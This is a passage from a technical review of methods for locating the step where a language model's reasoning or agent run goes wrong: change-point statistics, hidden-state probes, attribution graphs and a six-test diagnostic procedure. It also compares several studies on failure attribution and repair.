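For example, suppose the measurements follow a normal distribution with variance 1 and their mean rises from 0 to 1. Then D = 0.5, and a threshold of 5 gives an average of at least 148 measurements before a false alarm and a delay of about 10 measurements. That delay may be acceptable if each measurement is a token, but if each is a step, a ten-step trace would end before the alarm.

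The alarm also comes later than the estimated start of the change, which is the first step after W was last at zero. This invented trace has a threshold of 2.5:

| Step | ln(f₁/f₀) | W | Probability that the change began here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | 0.0 | 11% |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.0 | 31% |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 51% |
| 4 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 7% |

The alarm comes at step 4, but the estimated start is step 3. The last column shows the probability that the change began at each step, assuming that it began at one of the four and that each was equally likely beforehand. Step 2 also has a substantial probability.

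These calculations require f₀ and f₁. With token labels, a researcher can fit f₀ to the tokens before the error and f₁ to those after it. With only whole-answer labels, right answers can supply f₀ if they contain no errors, but each wrong answer mixes the two distributions in unknown proportions. The method then has to infer the starting point τ of the change in every wrong trace as well as f₁. For a trace with n measurements, the likelihood is a sum over all possible starting points:

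Σ_τ P(τ) · Π_{t<τ} f₀(xₜ) · Π_{t≥τ} f₁(xₜ)

A common way to fit such a model is to alternate between estimating the probability of each starting point from the current f₁, as in the last column of the table, and refitting f₁ with those probabilities as weights. The delay bounds no longer apply directly because they assume the distributions are known.

The fitted starting point may also differ from where the error starts. If the measurements don't change when the trace states the old price, but do change at the contradiction with the amendment, the model finds where the error is exposed. If the measurements change whenever a trace moves from reading to arithmetic, the model may find that transition instead, unless f₀ also allows for it. A trace that corrects its mistake breaks the assumption of a single lasting change, and a truncated trace may contain no change.

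## Can hidden states show the failing step?

If a model's hidden states showed where its reasoning went wrong, a probe could locate the failure without rollouts or repeated runs. Studies of such probes seem to disagree about whether this works, partly because they test different tasks. Subhnil and colleagues separate three:

- Detection means predicting whether the final answer will be wrong.
- Value estimation means predicting the continuation value, the chance that the model will still reach the correct answer from a given step.
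- Localisation means naming the step at which the trace failed.

A probe can be good at detecting wrong answers but useless for locating the error. For example, a probe that measures only how hard the question is might give the trace a 30% chance of success at every step. Its prediction that the answer is wrong will usually be correct, but it can't show which step failed because its output never changes.

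### Detecting wrong answers

Subhnil and colleagues trained probes on hidden states from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, which had attempted 35,854 hard mathematics problems, usually four times each. For every step of a trace, a probe reads the hidden states of one token at layers 23 and 24. The four main probes learn from different labels:

| Probe | Training label | Training traces |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Whole-answer label, copied to every step | Right and wrong |
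| Combined | Whole-answer label for right traces, share of successful rollouts for wrong ones | Right and wrong |
| Value | Share of successful rollouts at each step | Wrong, but recoverable at the start |
| Pointer | The unrecoverable step, along with the type of failure | Wrong |

The confidence probe predicted whether the final answer was right with an AUC of 0.81 for both models. A text-only baseline reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger one, using eleven features of the trace, such as where the answer appears and how often the model checks its work or backtracks. The probe led by about 0.035, less than the 0.05 that the researchers had set in advance as the minimum lead that would count as evidence that a probe used information in the hidden states. However, adding the probe's score to the text features raised their AUC by about 0.04, so the hidden states probably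 held information that those features missed.

The probe's probabilities were accurate on average, but it missed most wrong answers. The table shows the percentage of wrong traces whose predicted chance of being right was at least 50% at the final step.

| Type of failure | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap (almost never solvable) | 72% | 80% |
| PIT (became unrecoverable partway) | 71% | 81% |
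| Near miss (still recoverable at the end) | 49% | 47% |

The probe can miss many wrong answers and still give accurate probabilities, because about 80% of all traces were right and most should therefore score above 50%. A higher cut-off would catch more wrong answers but also flag more right ones. The cut-off doesn't explain why the probe missed so many more PITs than near misses. After controls for trace length, difficulty, answer position and the initial chance of success, the gap was still 12.5 percentage points for the larger model. It was 3.7 points for the smaller one, below the 8-point minimum the researchers had set in advance.

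Accurate continuation values would give the opposite ordering. At the last tested step, more than 10% of rollouts succeed in a near miss, compared with at most 10% in a PIT. Yet with Qwen3-8B, the confidence probe scored the PIT higher than the near miss in 76% of random pairs. Successful traces may look more like traces with a settled wrong answer than like traces whose answer is still open, although the study did not test this.

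The combined probe, reading the same hidden states, gave the PIT the higher score in only 40% of pairs. For Qwen3-4B, the figures were 67% with the confidence probe and 36% with the combined one. Probes trained differently can therefore produce opposite orderings from the same states. The labels may not be the only reason, because the probes also differ in which steps they can read, how they weight steps and how long they are trained.

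### Estimating the chance of recovery

The value probe's estimates were less accurate than predicting zero at every step. The probe's average absolute error was 0.123 for the smaller model, compared with 0.104 for predicting zero, and 0.126 for the larger model, compared with 0.109. This comparison puts the probe at some disadvantage, because its training favours the mean of the possible values, while absolute error favours the median. If four of five similar steps have a value of 0 and the fifth has a value of 0.5, predicting the mean of 0.1 gives an average error of 0.16, and predicting zero gives 0.10. The probe may therefore have learned something about the values despite its higher error.

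The probe's estimate at the last tested step separated near misses from PITs with an AUC of 0.91. But these two types differ by definition in the value the probe was trained to predict, so the result mainly shows that the probe fitted its training target.

Subhnil and colleagues also built a classifier to distinguish problems with capability gaps from problems with PITs, which would help a tester decide whether there is a failing step to look for. Its inputs are features from transcoders, which are networks that imitate a model's feed-forward blocks using only a few active features at once. The classifier's AUC was 0.67 for the smaller model and 0.72 for the larger, compared with 0.62 and 0.67 for the best baselines that didn't use hidden states. The improvement was significant at the 0.05 level only for the larger model. The classifier works only on a completed trace already known to be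 wrong, and it doesn't identify the failing step.

### A rule that knows only the length

Because unrecoverable steps tend to come late, Subhnil and colleagues compared their probes with a rule that ignores what a trace contains. For a trace with L steps, the length rule predicts

t = f · (L − 1), rounded to the nearest step

They chose the fraction f to fit other traces. With f = 0.8, the rule picks step 15 of a 20-step trace. A prediction counts as a hit if it falls within two steps of the labelled step. A hit can therefore leave five steps to search, which is at least 2,000 tokens because each step has at least 400.

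The table gives hit rates for probes that read hidden states alone. The final-label probe learns from whole-answer labels and picks the step with the steepest fall in its predicted value.

| Model and test traces | Probe | Hits by probe | Hits by length rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 2,289 PITs | Pointer | 46.3% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, 818 PITs with separate labels | Pointer | 42.9% | 44.6% |
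| Qwen3-4B, 205–242 PITs per run | Value | 36.4% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, 205–242 PITs per run | Final-label | 30.4% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, 2,805–2,918 PITs per run | Value | 42.9% | 50.3% |

No single probe beat the length rule. The pointer probe, which was trained on the unrecoverable steps themselves, did not beat it in any of ten runs on the largest Qwen3-4B test. Its average was close to the rule's, with a 95% interval for the difference from 2.6 points below to 1.4 points above. The researchers did not test a pointer probe on Qwen3-8B.

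The one exception was the average of five pointer probes' outputs, which beat the rule by 2.6 points, with an interval of 0.2 to 5.0. A second group of five, trained with a different weighting of the failure types, beat it by 1.7 points, but the interval included zero. The pointer probes seem to use some information beyond trace length, but the gain is small.

A step's position in the trace can also make a probe appear to detect the failure. With Qwen3-8B, the confidence probe's predicted chance of success was 3.5 points lower at the unrecoverable step than at the trace's other steps, but only 0.5 points lower than at steps in a similar relative position. With Qwen3-4B, the difference shrank from 2.1 points to 0.2, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

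Subhnil and colleagues note that an indexing error made the probes read tokens up to 512 places before the intended ones, so for about half of the traces, the reading for the final step came from an earlier step. They also note that the labels come from only 4 to 16 rollouts at about every second step, so many may be slightly wrong. They think the noisy labels matter more. Those labels limit both the probes and the length rule, whereas the misplaced readings put only the probes at a disadvantage. But given the minimum step length, a misplaced reading should usually be at most one step early, and the scoring allows an error of two steps.

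### Failure signals at the first step

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) report in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that a model's hidden states can predict failure from the first step of a trace. They trained a linear probe with whole-answer labels on 100 mathematics problems. On 89 traces from Qwen2.5-3B, the hidden state at the end of the first step gave an AUC of 0.787, compared with 0.800 for the full trace.

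The sample is small, and the 95% interval for the first-step AUC runs from 0.634 to 0.840, so the early signal could be much weaker than the full-trace signal. The full-trace probe reached 0.953 in a separate test on 200 problems, and the first step may not match that. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, the AUC was 0.686 at the first step and 0.852 for the full trace.

An early prediction may reflect only the difficulty of the problem. Suppose a model solves an easy problem in 90% of attempts and a hard one in 20%, and makes equally many attempts at each. A probe that only distinguishes the two problems will predict success with an AUC of 0.85 from the first token onwards, but it gives every attempt at the same problem the same score, so it cannot show which of those attempts will fail or at which step.

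To control for difficulty, Yuan and colleagues compared right and wrong traces for the same problem. Wrong traces had clearly higher error scores in three of four standard models, but only 13 to 24 problems per model had both kinds of trace. The difference was small in the fourth model, and in the DeepSeek model right traces scored slightly higher. The control also appears to use scores from complete traces, so it doesn't rule out difficulty as the explanation for the first-step result.

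Another test suggests that the probe is poor at distinguishing attempts at the same problem. When the probe chose one of 12 answers from Qwen2.5-3B, its accuracy was 62%, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for the most common answer. With Qwen2.5-7B, its accuracy was 70%, below the 72% for a random choice.

A classifier given only the words of the first step reached an AUC of 0.59, and right and wrong traces did not differ significantly in length. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the model conceals an error it has detected. But the word classifier may be a weak baseline, and finding a signal in the hidden states doesn't show that the model can use that signal. The study also has no step-level labels. If a trace about the contract file first goes wrong at step 9, a correct warning at step 1 predicts the outcome without locating the error.

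### Does changing the signal repair the answer?

Yuan and colleagues then tried to use the signal to improve answers. Subtracting the probe's error direction from the hidden states while the model wrote its answer raised accuracy by at most 4 percentage points, and the strongest setting lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 6 points. Asking the model to try again lowered accuracy by 3 points. Even when the researchers requested retries only for wrong answers, accuracy rose by only 1 point.

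They also took hidden states from a correct trace and substituted them into a new attempt at the same problem. Accuracy fell from 65% to 35% for the 3B model and stayed at 33% for the 7B model. An equal blend of the original and substituted states lowered accuracy to 0% for the 3B model and 7% for the 7B model.

Yuan and colleagues call the signal "diagnostic, not causal". The failed repairs show that it isn't an easy way to control the model, but it may still contribute to the error. States from another trace belong to different text, so inserting them can disrupt the output for reasons unrelated to correctness. In the same experiment, subtracting the error direction raised the 7B model's accuracy from 33% to 47%, but these percentages are consistent with only 15 attempts, so the gain may be two more correct answers.

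### The geometry of a first error

Alvarez and Baheri (2026), in *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, claim more success at a different task, finding the first step that annotators marked as wrong. They average the hidden states within each step into one point, so a trace becomes a path. They hypothesize that the path moves in similar ways between sound steps and makes an unusual jump at the first error.

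Their first detector, the teacher, works in four stages:

1. It centres the path on the average of the steps labelled correct, and divides by their spread.
2. It finds the 16 directions that best separate first errors from correct steps.
3. It measures each step's distance from the centre, the size of its movement and any change of direction.
4. A small network turns these measurements into an error probability, and the first step above a threshold is the predicted error.

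The directions in the second stage are the leading eigenvectors of

M = (μ₁ − μ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀ + C₁ − C₀

Here μ₀ and C₀ are the mean and covariance of the correct steps, and μ₁ and C₁ are those of the first errors. Alvarez and Baheri prove that these directions maximise the difference in "transport cost", the average squared distance from the cloud of correct states. They also prove that their rule probably finds the first error if that error causes a large enough jump, but the proof doesn't establish that errors cause such jumps.

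The teacher needs the step labels of the trace it is testing, so Alvarez and Baheri present it only as an upper bound on what hidden states reveal. Even that is doubtful, because the labels directly affect the measurements. Suppose a trace has three correct steps and its hidden states are pure noise. The teacher measures each step's distance from the average of the correct steps. Each correct step is part of that average, so its expected squared distance is two-thirds of the noise variance, compared with four-thirds for a wrong step. The teacher could therefore tell correct steps from wrong ones even if the hidden states contained no sign of an error.

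A second detector, the student, is trained on step labels and the teacher's outputs, then applied to new traces without labels. The table compares it with the best of four baselines, which use token probabilities, attention or a linear probe. AUC measures how well each method separates wrong steps from correct ones.

| Test set | Student, AUC | Best baseline, AUC | Student, first error found | Best baseline, first error found |
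|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench | 0.750 | 0.678 | 34.4% | 46.3% |
| PRM800K | 0.998 | 0.913 | 92.9% | 68.8% |
| HaluEval | 0.884 | 0.786 | 78.6% | 68.7% |
| TruthfulQA | 0.965 | 0.900 | 96.8% | 89.3% |

ProcessBench and PRM800K contain mathematics solutions. On ProcessBench, the student separated steps better than any baseline but located first errors less often than three of them. HaluEval and TruthfulQA test factual claims. When an answer is a single sentence, detecting the error also locates it.

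None of the baselines uses trace length or step position, although the scoring makes both important. Every step after the first error counts as wrong, so all the wrong steps in a trace come after the correct ones. Scoring each step by its number alone would therefore rank the steps within a trace perfectly. It would do less well across traces, because errors begin at different points, but it might still be a strong baseline.

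The student also transferred poorly. Its AUC was about 0.94 on the language model it was trained on, but between 0.33 and 0.59 on other models. This is not surprising, because different models represent text differently. But performance could also drop sharply on a new dataset. When PRM800K was left out of the training data, the student found only 9.7% of the first errors in that dataset.

Subhnil and colleagues tested a simpler geometric score, the distance between each step's hidden state and those from correct traces for the same problem. Its AUC for identifying the unrecoverable step was 0.55 to 0.56, while the step's relative position alone gave 0.63 to 0.74. This shows why Alvarez and Baheri's results need a position baseline, but it doesn't refute them, because their method and target are different.

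### Checking steps from attribution graphs

In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to predict whether a reasoning step is correct from the computation behind it. They replaced the feed-forward blocks of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with transcoders and built an attribution graph at the last token of each step. The graph's nodes are input tokens, active transcoder features and possible output tokens, and its edges measure how strongly one node contributes to another. The classifier uses properties of this graph, such as the number of active features and the density of their connections.

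The classifier trains on step-level labels. For logical and arithmetic expressions, Zhao and colleagues kept a label only when a larger Llama model and a checking program agreed. For GSM8K word problems, they used only the larger model's labels. They discarded all steps after the first wrong one, so the classifier has to separate first errors from correct steps.

| Task | Share of steps that are wrong | Graph method, AUC | Best baseline, AUC | Correct steps flagged when 95% of errors are caught |
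|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical expressions | 0.2% | 0.76 | 0.59 | 79% |
| Arithmetic expressions | 1.2% | 0.92 | 0.76 | 37% |
| GSM8K | 6.6% | 0.70 | 0.63 | 80% |

The method beat every baseline, but it would be hard to use for finding errors. Among 1,000 steps from GSM8K, a threshold that caught 63 of the 66 wrong steps would also flag about 740 of the 934 correct ones. The patterns were also specific to each task. The classifier trained on arithmetic had an AUC of only 0.57 on GSM8K.

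The baselines used token probabilities and hidden states. They did not include a text classifier like the one Subhnil and colleagues used, or a rule based on trace length or step position. The graph method kept its lead among arithmetic problems with the same number of operations, which partly controls for difficulty. This comparison doesn't control for a step's position in its trace, and discarding the steps after an error makes every wrong step the last one in its trace.

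Zhao and colleagues also built the graphs one step earlier, before the model wrote the step in question. On arithmetic, the AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.86, but on GSM8K it stayed at 0.70. For word problems, the method may therefore be detecting the difficulty of the next step rather than an error in carrying it out.

Interventions give more direct evidence about individual errors. For 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model calculated 5 + 9 = 14 but then multiplied by 7 before adding the other 7. Zhao and colleagues traced this to a very active feature associated with multiplication. When they set that feature to zero, the model added 7 first and reached the correct answer, 147. They corrected another error by strengthening a weak feature. These changes were much more specific than those of Yuan and colleagues, but two selected cases don't show how often such repairs work.

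### How much the targets explain

The four studies differ in their labels and controls as well as in their targets.

| Study | Training labels | Target | Baselines | Control for trace length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subhnil and colleagues (localisation) | Unrecoverable steps, rollout results or whole-answer labels | Unrecoverable step | Length rule | Yes, fitted for each test |
| Yuan and colleagues | Whole-answer labels | Wrong final answer | First-step text, model confidence, agreement between answers | Compared lengths, with no length rule |
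| Alvarez and Baheri | Step labels | First step marked wrong | Token probabilities, attention, linear probe | None reported |
| Zhao and colleagues | Step labels | Correctness of each step up to the first error | Token probabilities, hidden-state methods | None in the main comparison |

The different targets can explain part of the disagreement, because a model can recover from an invalid step or fail after a valid one. Hidden states might therefore show that a calculation is wrong without showing whether the model can still recover from it.

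The size of a step matters too. Zhao and colleagues often read the computation right after a single operation, such as 7 × 14. Subhnil and colleagues read only one token for each stretch of at least 400 tokens, which may contain many operations, so they could easily miss a brief sign of an error.

The positive results are also further from localisation than the measures suggest. Suppose a trace has ten steps, one of them wrong, and that the scores are independent and normally distributed with equal spread. A detector with an AUC of 0.70 would then rank the wrong step first in only about 26% of traces, and one with an AUC of 0.92 would do so in about 68%.

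The difference in targets doesn't explain why Alvarez and Baheri's student model did worse than simple baselines at finding first errors on ProcessBench. It also doesn't show whether either method with positive results would beat a rule based on position. Testing that would require labelling the same traces for both the first invalid step and the unrecoverable step, then fitting a separate position rule to each target.

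These experiments all used short questions, and none tested whether hidden states reflect a conflict between a step and a distant passage, such as the one between the old price and the amendment in the contract file.

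## Telling the six failures apart in one wrong answer

Different failures can produce the same wrong figure, so the tester cannot identify the cause from the reply alone. Running six tests in a fixed order narrows it down. The tester needs the log of the run, the correct answer and the annotated evidence.

Suppose an agent replies that the customer owes 25,500 and sends a payment request for that amount. The results below are invented for illustration.

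1. **Check the stop reason.** The output ended normally, and the model received the whole file.
2. **Re-score the answer and compare it with the trace.** A balance of 25,500 is wrong in any format, and the trace reached the same figure.
3. **Supply the oracle evidence.** The agent is right in 3 of 20 new runs with the full file and in 19 of 20 with the oracle evidence alone.
4. **Compare copied values with their source.** The trace gives the price as 48,000, which matches the original clause but not the amendment. Both payments are correct.
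5. **Correct one value and continue.** With the price changed to 52,000, 18 of 20 continuations reach 29,500, compared with 2 of 20 from the unchanged text.
6. **Freeze the state before the action.** A saved copy of the run, stopped just before the payment request, shows a request for 25,500, the same as the trace's conclusion.

This is a selection failure because the model used a clause that the amendment overrides, and its later steps followed correctly from the wrong price. Other results would have ruled out other failures.

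| Test | Outcome | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Stop reason | Output complete | Truncation |
| Stop reason | Output broke off | Nothing, since the trace may also contain an error |
| Re-scored answer | Right in content | A wrong answer; the fault is in the format or the scoring |
| Re-scored answer | Wrong, but the trace soundly reached 29,500 | Selection, copying and reasoning failures |
| Re-scored answer | Wrong, and the same as the trace's conclusion | A final-answer error |
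| Oracle evidence | Usually right | A general inability to answer from the evidence |
| Oracle evidence | Usually wrong | A missed passage as the only problem |
| Copied values | Match the right passage | Selection and copying failures for those values |
| Copied values | Match the wrong passage | A copying error |
| Corrected value | Far more successes than the control | A later error that would usually spoil the answer anyway |
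| Corrected value | No more successes than the control | That value as the only problem |
| State before the action | Call matches the conclusion | A wrong argument in the call |
| State before the action | Right call, wrong result | An error by the model |

*CausalFlow* (2026) describes a system that automates the fifth test for agents. The system changes one step of a failed run, re-executes everything after it and looks for the smallest change that makes the run succeed.

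### Why the order matters

The first check is for truncation, because truncation can look like a selection failure. This happens when the model's trace is cut off with the full file but finishes with the oracle evidence.

Format errors can be just as misleading. Jin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, ran agents built on four models through nine benchmarks, changing one part of the agent at a time. On SQuAD, which required an exact match, Qwen3.5-9B scored about 11% with a minimal prompt, although 96.1% of its replies contained a correct answer. An 18-word instruction to return the shortest span from the supplied text raised the score by 66 points. Most of that gain came from the format, not from better reading. (A reply can contain the right words and still give a wrong answer, so 96.1% is an upper estimate.)

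Instructions optimised for Qwen3.5-9B lowered GPT-5.6-sol's score on HotpotQA from 62.0% to 13.6%, but the share of replies containing a correct answer fell only from 76.8% to 74.1%. The instructions led the model to fill the answer field with a worksheet of extracted facts.

The third and fourth tests can run in either order, because comparing copied values only requires reading the existing trace. But the comparison has to come before the correction, which would fix either a selection failure or a copying error and so couldn't distinguish them. Freezing the state is the last step in the diagnosis, but the tester has to arrange it before the run because a payment request can't be unsent.

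The third test, which uses two of Xia's four conditions, also measures new runs rather than the one that failed. A model that usually misses the amendment may have found it in the failed run and made a different mistake. With only 20 runs per condition, small differences may be due to chance.

### Two errors, cancelling errors and corrected errors

The fifth test assumes there is one mistake to correct. Suppose the trace uses the old price and also miscopies the payment of 9,500. The balance is wrong if the payment is copied as 8,500, but if it is copied as 5,500, the two errors cancel and the balance is correct.

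| Correction | Balance with 8,500 | Balance with 5,500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26,500 | 29,500 |
| Price only | 30,500 | 33,500 |
| Payment only | 25,500 | 25,500 |
| Both | 29,500 | 29,500 |

In the first case, neither correction alone gives the right answer, so a tester who tries them separately might wrongly rule out both values as sources of the error. The tester can avoid this by keeping the first correction while making the second. The answer still first loses its grounding at the price.

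In the second case, the whole-answer label is "right", so nobody has a reason to start the tests. Correcting either error alone makes the answer wrong, and continuations from the uncorrected trace would nearly always succeed, so only the comparison with the source reveals the errors.

An error that the model later corrects can attract blame it doesn't deserve. Suppose the trace starts from 48,000, finds the amendment, switches to 52,000 and then subtracts incorrectly. The tester corrects the first price, and 16 of 20 continuations succeed. That looks convincing, but each continuation is also a new chance to subtract correctly. If 15 of 20 continuations from the uncorrected price succeed as well, the old price made little difference. (These counts are also invented.)

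### Right answers without the evidence, and omissions

A model that remembers the price from training can give the right balance without using the amendment. None of the six tests would detect this, because there is no wrong answer to explain. Altering the price in the amendment, as described under evidence selection, would detect it, because a model that relies on memory would still report 29,500.

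An omission is harder to locate because it doesn't correspond to any token in the trace. Sometimes a later statement reveals it. If the agent leaves out the second payment and then writes "the payments come to 13,000", a checker can mark that sentence. But if the agent sends the request without first checking whether the customer disputes the bill, as it should have, everything it wrote may be true, and the checker would then have no false sentence to mark.

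The position of such an omission is a range, from when the agent could first have made the check to when the request goes out. Inserting the check anywhere in that range may prevent the failure, so a successful insertion doesn't identify one faulty step. Labelling the action that needed the check gives a consistent position, but that choice is a convention.

Jin and colleagues found a real example in tasks that require following a procedure. An agent built on Qwen3.5-9B made a payment although a required condition was not met. The software raised no error, so a version of the agent that could retry after an error message had nothing to respond to. Written instructions that included the missing check raised the score on these tasks by 13 to 15 points in three of the four software setups.

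Even with access to the stored data, a tester may be unable to tell which component lost a fact. *MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests memory systems, which summarise earlier conversations, store the results and retrieve them later. It checks whether a needed fact is in the store, whether it kept its important details, whether the system retrieved it and whether the model used it. If the fact is missing from the store, either the summary or the storage step may have lost it. *MemFail* counts all such cases as storage errors by convention.

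### Assigning a failure to the earliest component

*Doctor-RAG* (Jiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar sequence of checks into a system that repairs failed answers. The agents alternate between reasoning and searching Wikipedia to answer questions that need several facts. The system assigns each failure to the earliest component that makes the run unrecoverable without intervention.

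A small model reads the log and first looks for a format error, meaning a correct answer in the wrong form. If the answer is wrong in content, the model judges whether the retrieved passages were sufficient. If they were, it labels the failure a reasoning error. If they weren't, it examines the search queries. It labels the failure a retriever error if a sound query failed to find the evidence, and a search error if the query was misguided. When a run contains several errors, the model labels it by the earliest one.

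"Unrecoverable" has a looser meaning here than in the rollout studies. The model judges from the log whether an error is unrecoverable, without running continuations to measure the chance of success. The two parts of the rule can also conflict. In the six-step contract trace, the wrong date is the earliest error, but the run could easily recover from it.

The order of the checks can also cause the system to miss an earlier failure. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that a model can infer the right answer from partial evidence or memory and then give it in the wrong form. Their system labels this a format error and rewrites the answer, even though the answer lost its grounding earlier.

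Each label leads to a different repair, and the system keeps the part of the run before the error. With one type of agent on Qwen3-8B, this method repaired 21.8% of failures, compared with 12.2% for starting over. With another agent, the rates were 19.8% and 16.6%. The next table gives repair rates across all the agents and question sets, split by whether the diagnosis agreed with a reference label.

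| Error type | Intended repair | Diagnosis agreed | Diagnosis disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Rewrite the answer | 41.3% | 11.1% |
| Reasoning | Reason again from the point of failure | 26.5% | 15.8% |
| Retriever | Reword the queries and fetch more passages | 17.7% | 12.2% |
| Search | Plan new reasoning and searches | 16.5% | 7.2% |
| All | – | 22.1% | 10.5% |

The diagnosis matched the reference label in 81.3% of cases. But Qwen3.5-Plus wrote both the reference labels and the labels in the diagnosis model's training examples, so this figure mainly measures how well the small model learned to imitate the large one.

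### Why published shares of failure differ

Studies that sort failures by stage can reach nearly opposite results. *Chain-of-Memory* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined 118 errors on LongMemEval, which asks questions about chat histories of about 115,000 tokens, and attributed 74.6% to reasoning and 25.4% to retrieval. Garg and colleagues found almost no reasoning errors on most of their tasks.

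| | Xu and colleagues | Garg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the system stores | Original messages | Mostly summaries, notes or extracted facts |
| Stages that can fail | Retrieval, reasoning | Storage, summary, retrieval, reasoning |
| Typical difficulty | Ordering events, counting, tracking changes | Preserving and finding details |
| Answering model | Probably Qwen3-32B | GPT-5 mini |

The number of errors matches Qwen3-32B's score of 76.4% on 500 questions. Garg and colleagues designed their tasks to strain memory, and most of their questions are easy once the right facts are available. A system that stores the original messages can't lose details in a summary.

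How the categories are defined also affects the share of errors in each. Xu and colleagues count a model's preference for outdated information over a more recent update as a reasoning error, but in the contract file the same mistake is a selection failure. These cases make up 12 of the 88 reasoning errors (13.6%). Counting them as selection failures would raise the combined share of retrieval and selection failures from 25% to 36%.

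Testing a model on only the annotated evidence (oracle evidence) provides a partial check on the labels. In this setting, Qwen3-32B answered 81.8% of the questions correctly, and its errors fell from 118 to 91. The drop of 27 is close to the 30 errors labelled as retrieval failures, but it is a net figure, and some of the improvement may come from removing distractor text.

The answering model also affects the shares. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 89.2% with the full chat histories, so a stronger model could probably avoid many of the remaining errors. In the same memory system, it would make fewer reasoning errors, so retrieval failures would make up a larger share of the total even if their number stayed the same.

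### A repair does not prove a cause

A successful repair shows that a change was enough to correct the answer, but other changes might have worked too. Restating the amendment near the question supplies a passage the model missed, but the restatement experiment by Karim and colleagues suggested that it can also help a model that found the price and failed to report it. *DoVer* (2025), which tests explanations of agent failures by editing the suspected step and replaying the run, notes that many failures have more than one workable repair.

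In Jiao and colleagues' study, repairs succeeded in 10.5% of the cases where the diagnosis did not match the reference. Some of those diagnoses may have been right and the reference wrong, but a repair can also succeed for reasons unrelated to the diagnosis. For example, a new search returns more passages and gives the model another chance to reason.

Jin and colleagues labelled failures before looking at which changes fixed them. Switching to a stronger model fixed the most failures of every type, so its success is weak evidence of what went wrong. Error messages and retries were more specific. They fixed 33.5% of execution failures, compared with 18.4% for the best alternative that kept the same model. In 59.7% of all comparisons, no single change tested led to success, so a failed repair doesn't rule out a suspected cause.

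A repair is more informative if it should work for one suspected cause but not the other. To separate a selection failure from a final-answer error, the tester can keep the trace unchanged and resample only the reply. If the trace reached 29,500, many of the new replies should be right. If it reached 25,500 from the old price, they should rarely be right. Restating the amendment is less informative because it could help in both cases.

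### Which failed traces an intervention rescues

Islah, Abbes and colleagues (2026), in *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable*, compared several repairs on the same failed problems. They used models of up to about 4 billion parameters on school mathematics, code prediction and graduate science questions, all with short inputs. The models made ten attempts at each problem, and the main analysis covers 1,423 cases in which a model failed at least once. The researchers tried five interventions:

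- sample another answer
- make sampling more random at one suspicious point in the trace
- mix in the token scores of an earlier version of the model at that point
- mix them in at a random point
- mix them in at every point

A suspicious point is one where the model and its earlier version, from before the final stage of training, disagree unusually strongly. The mixed score of a token is

z = 0.7 · z_model + 0.3 · z_earlier

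Mixing can change which token ranks first. Suppose the model scores a wrong token 5.0 and the right one 4.5, while the earlier version scores them 1.0 and 4.0. The mixed scores are 3.8 and 4.35, so the right token now ranks first. Sampling more randomly makes the right token more likely but can't make it rank first.

Retrying was enough in 43% of cases, and nothing worked in 20%. In the other 37.1% (528 cases), which Islah and colleagues call "Steerable-Hard", retrying failed at least half the time and another intervention did better by at least 5 percentage points.

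They then chose an intervention for each case using only the token probabilities in its failed traces, not the text. This raised the success rate from 16.3% to 28.5% in the Steerable-Hard cases but lowered it by 7.2 percentage points in the rest. Overall, it did about as well as trying again (37.3% against 37.2%).

Some of the 12.2-point gain may come from how the researchers defined the group, because the definition selects cases in which retrying happened to do badly and something else happened to do well. Suppose all five interventions have a true success rate of 30% and each gets ten attempts. By chance alone, about 71% of cases would meet the definition, and retrying would appear to succeed only 24% of the time in those cases. A second set of attempts, not used to choose the cases, would show how much of the gain is real.

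The interventions were also a poor guide to where the trace went wrong. In the Steerable-Hard cases, mixing at a random point did better than mixing at the suspicious point by 6.9 percentage points for the Qwen3 models, did worse by 11.4 points for a distilled DeepSeek model, and tied for Phi-4-mini. If mixing at a random point can rescue an answer about as often as mixing at the suspicious one, a rescue does not show that the error was at the point where the mixing was done.
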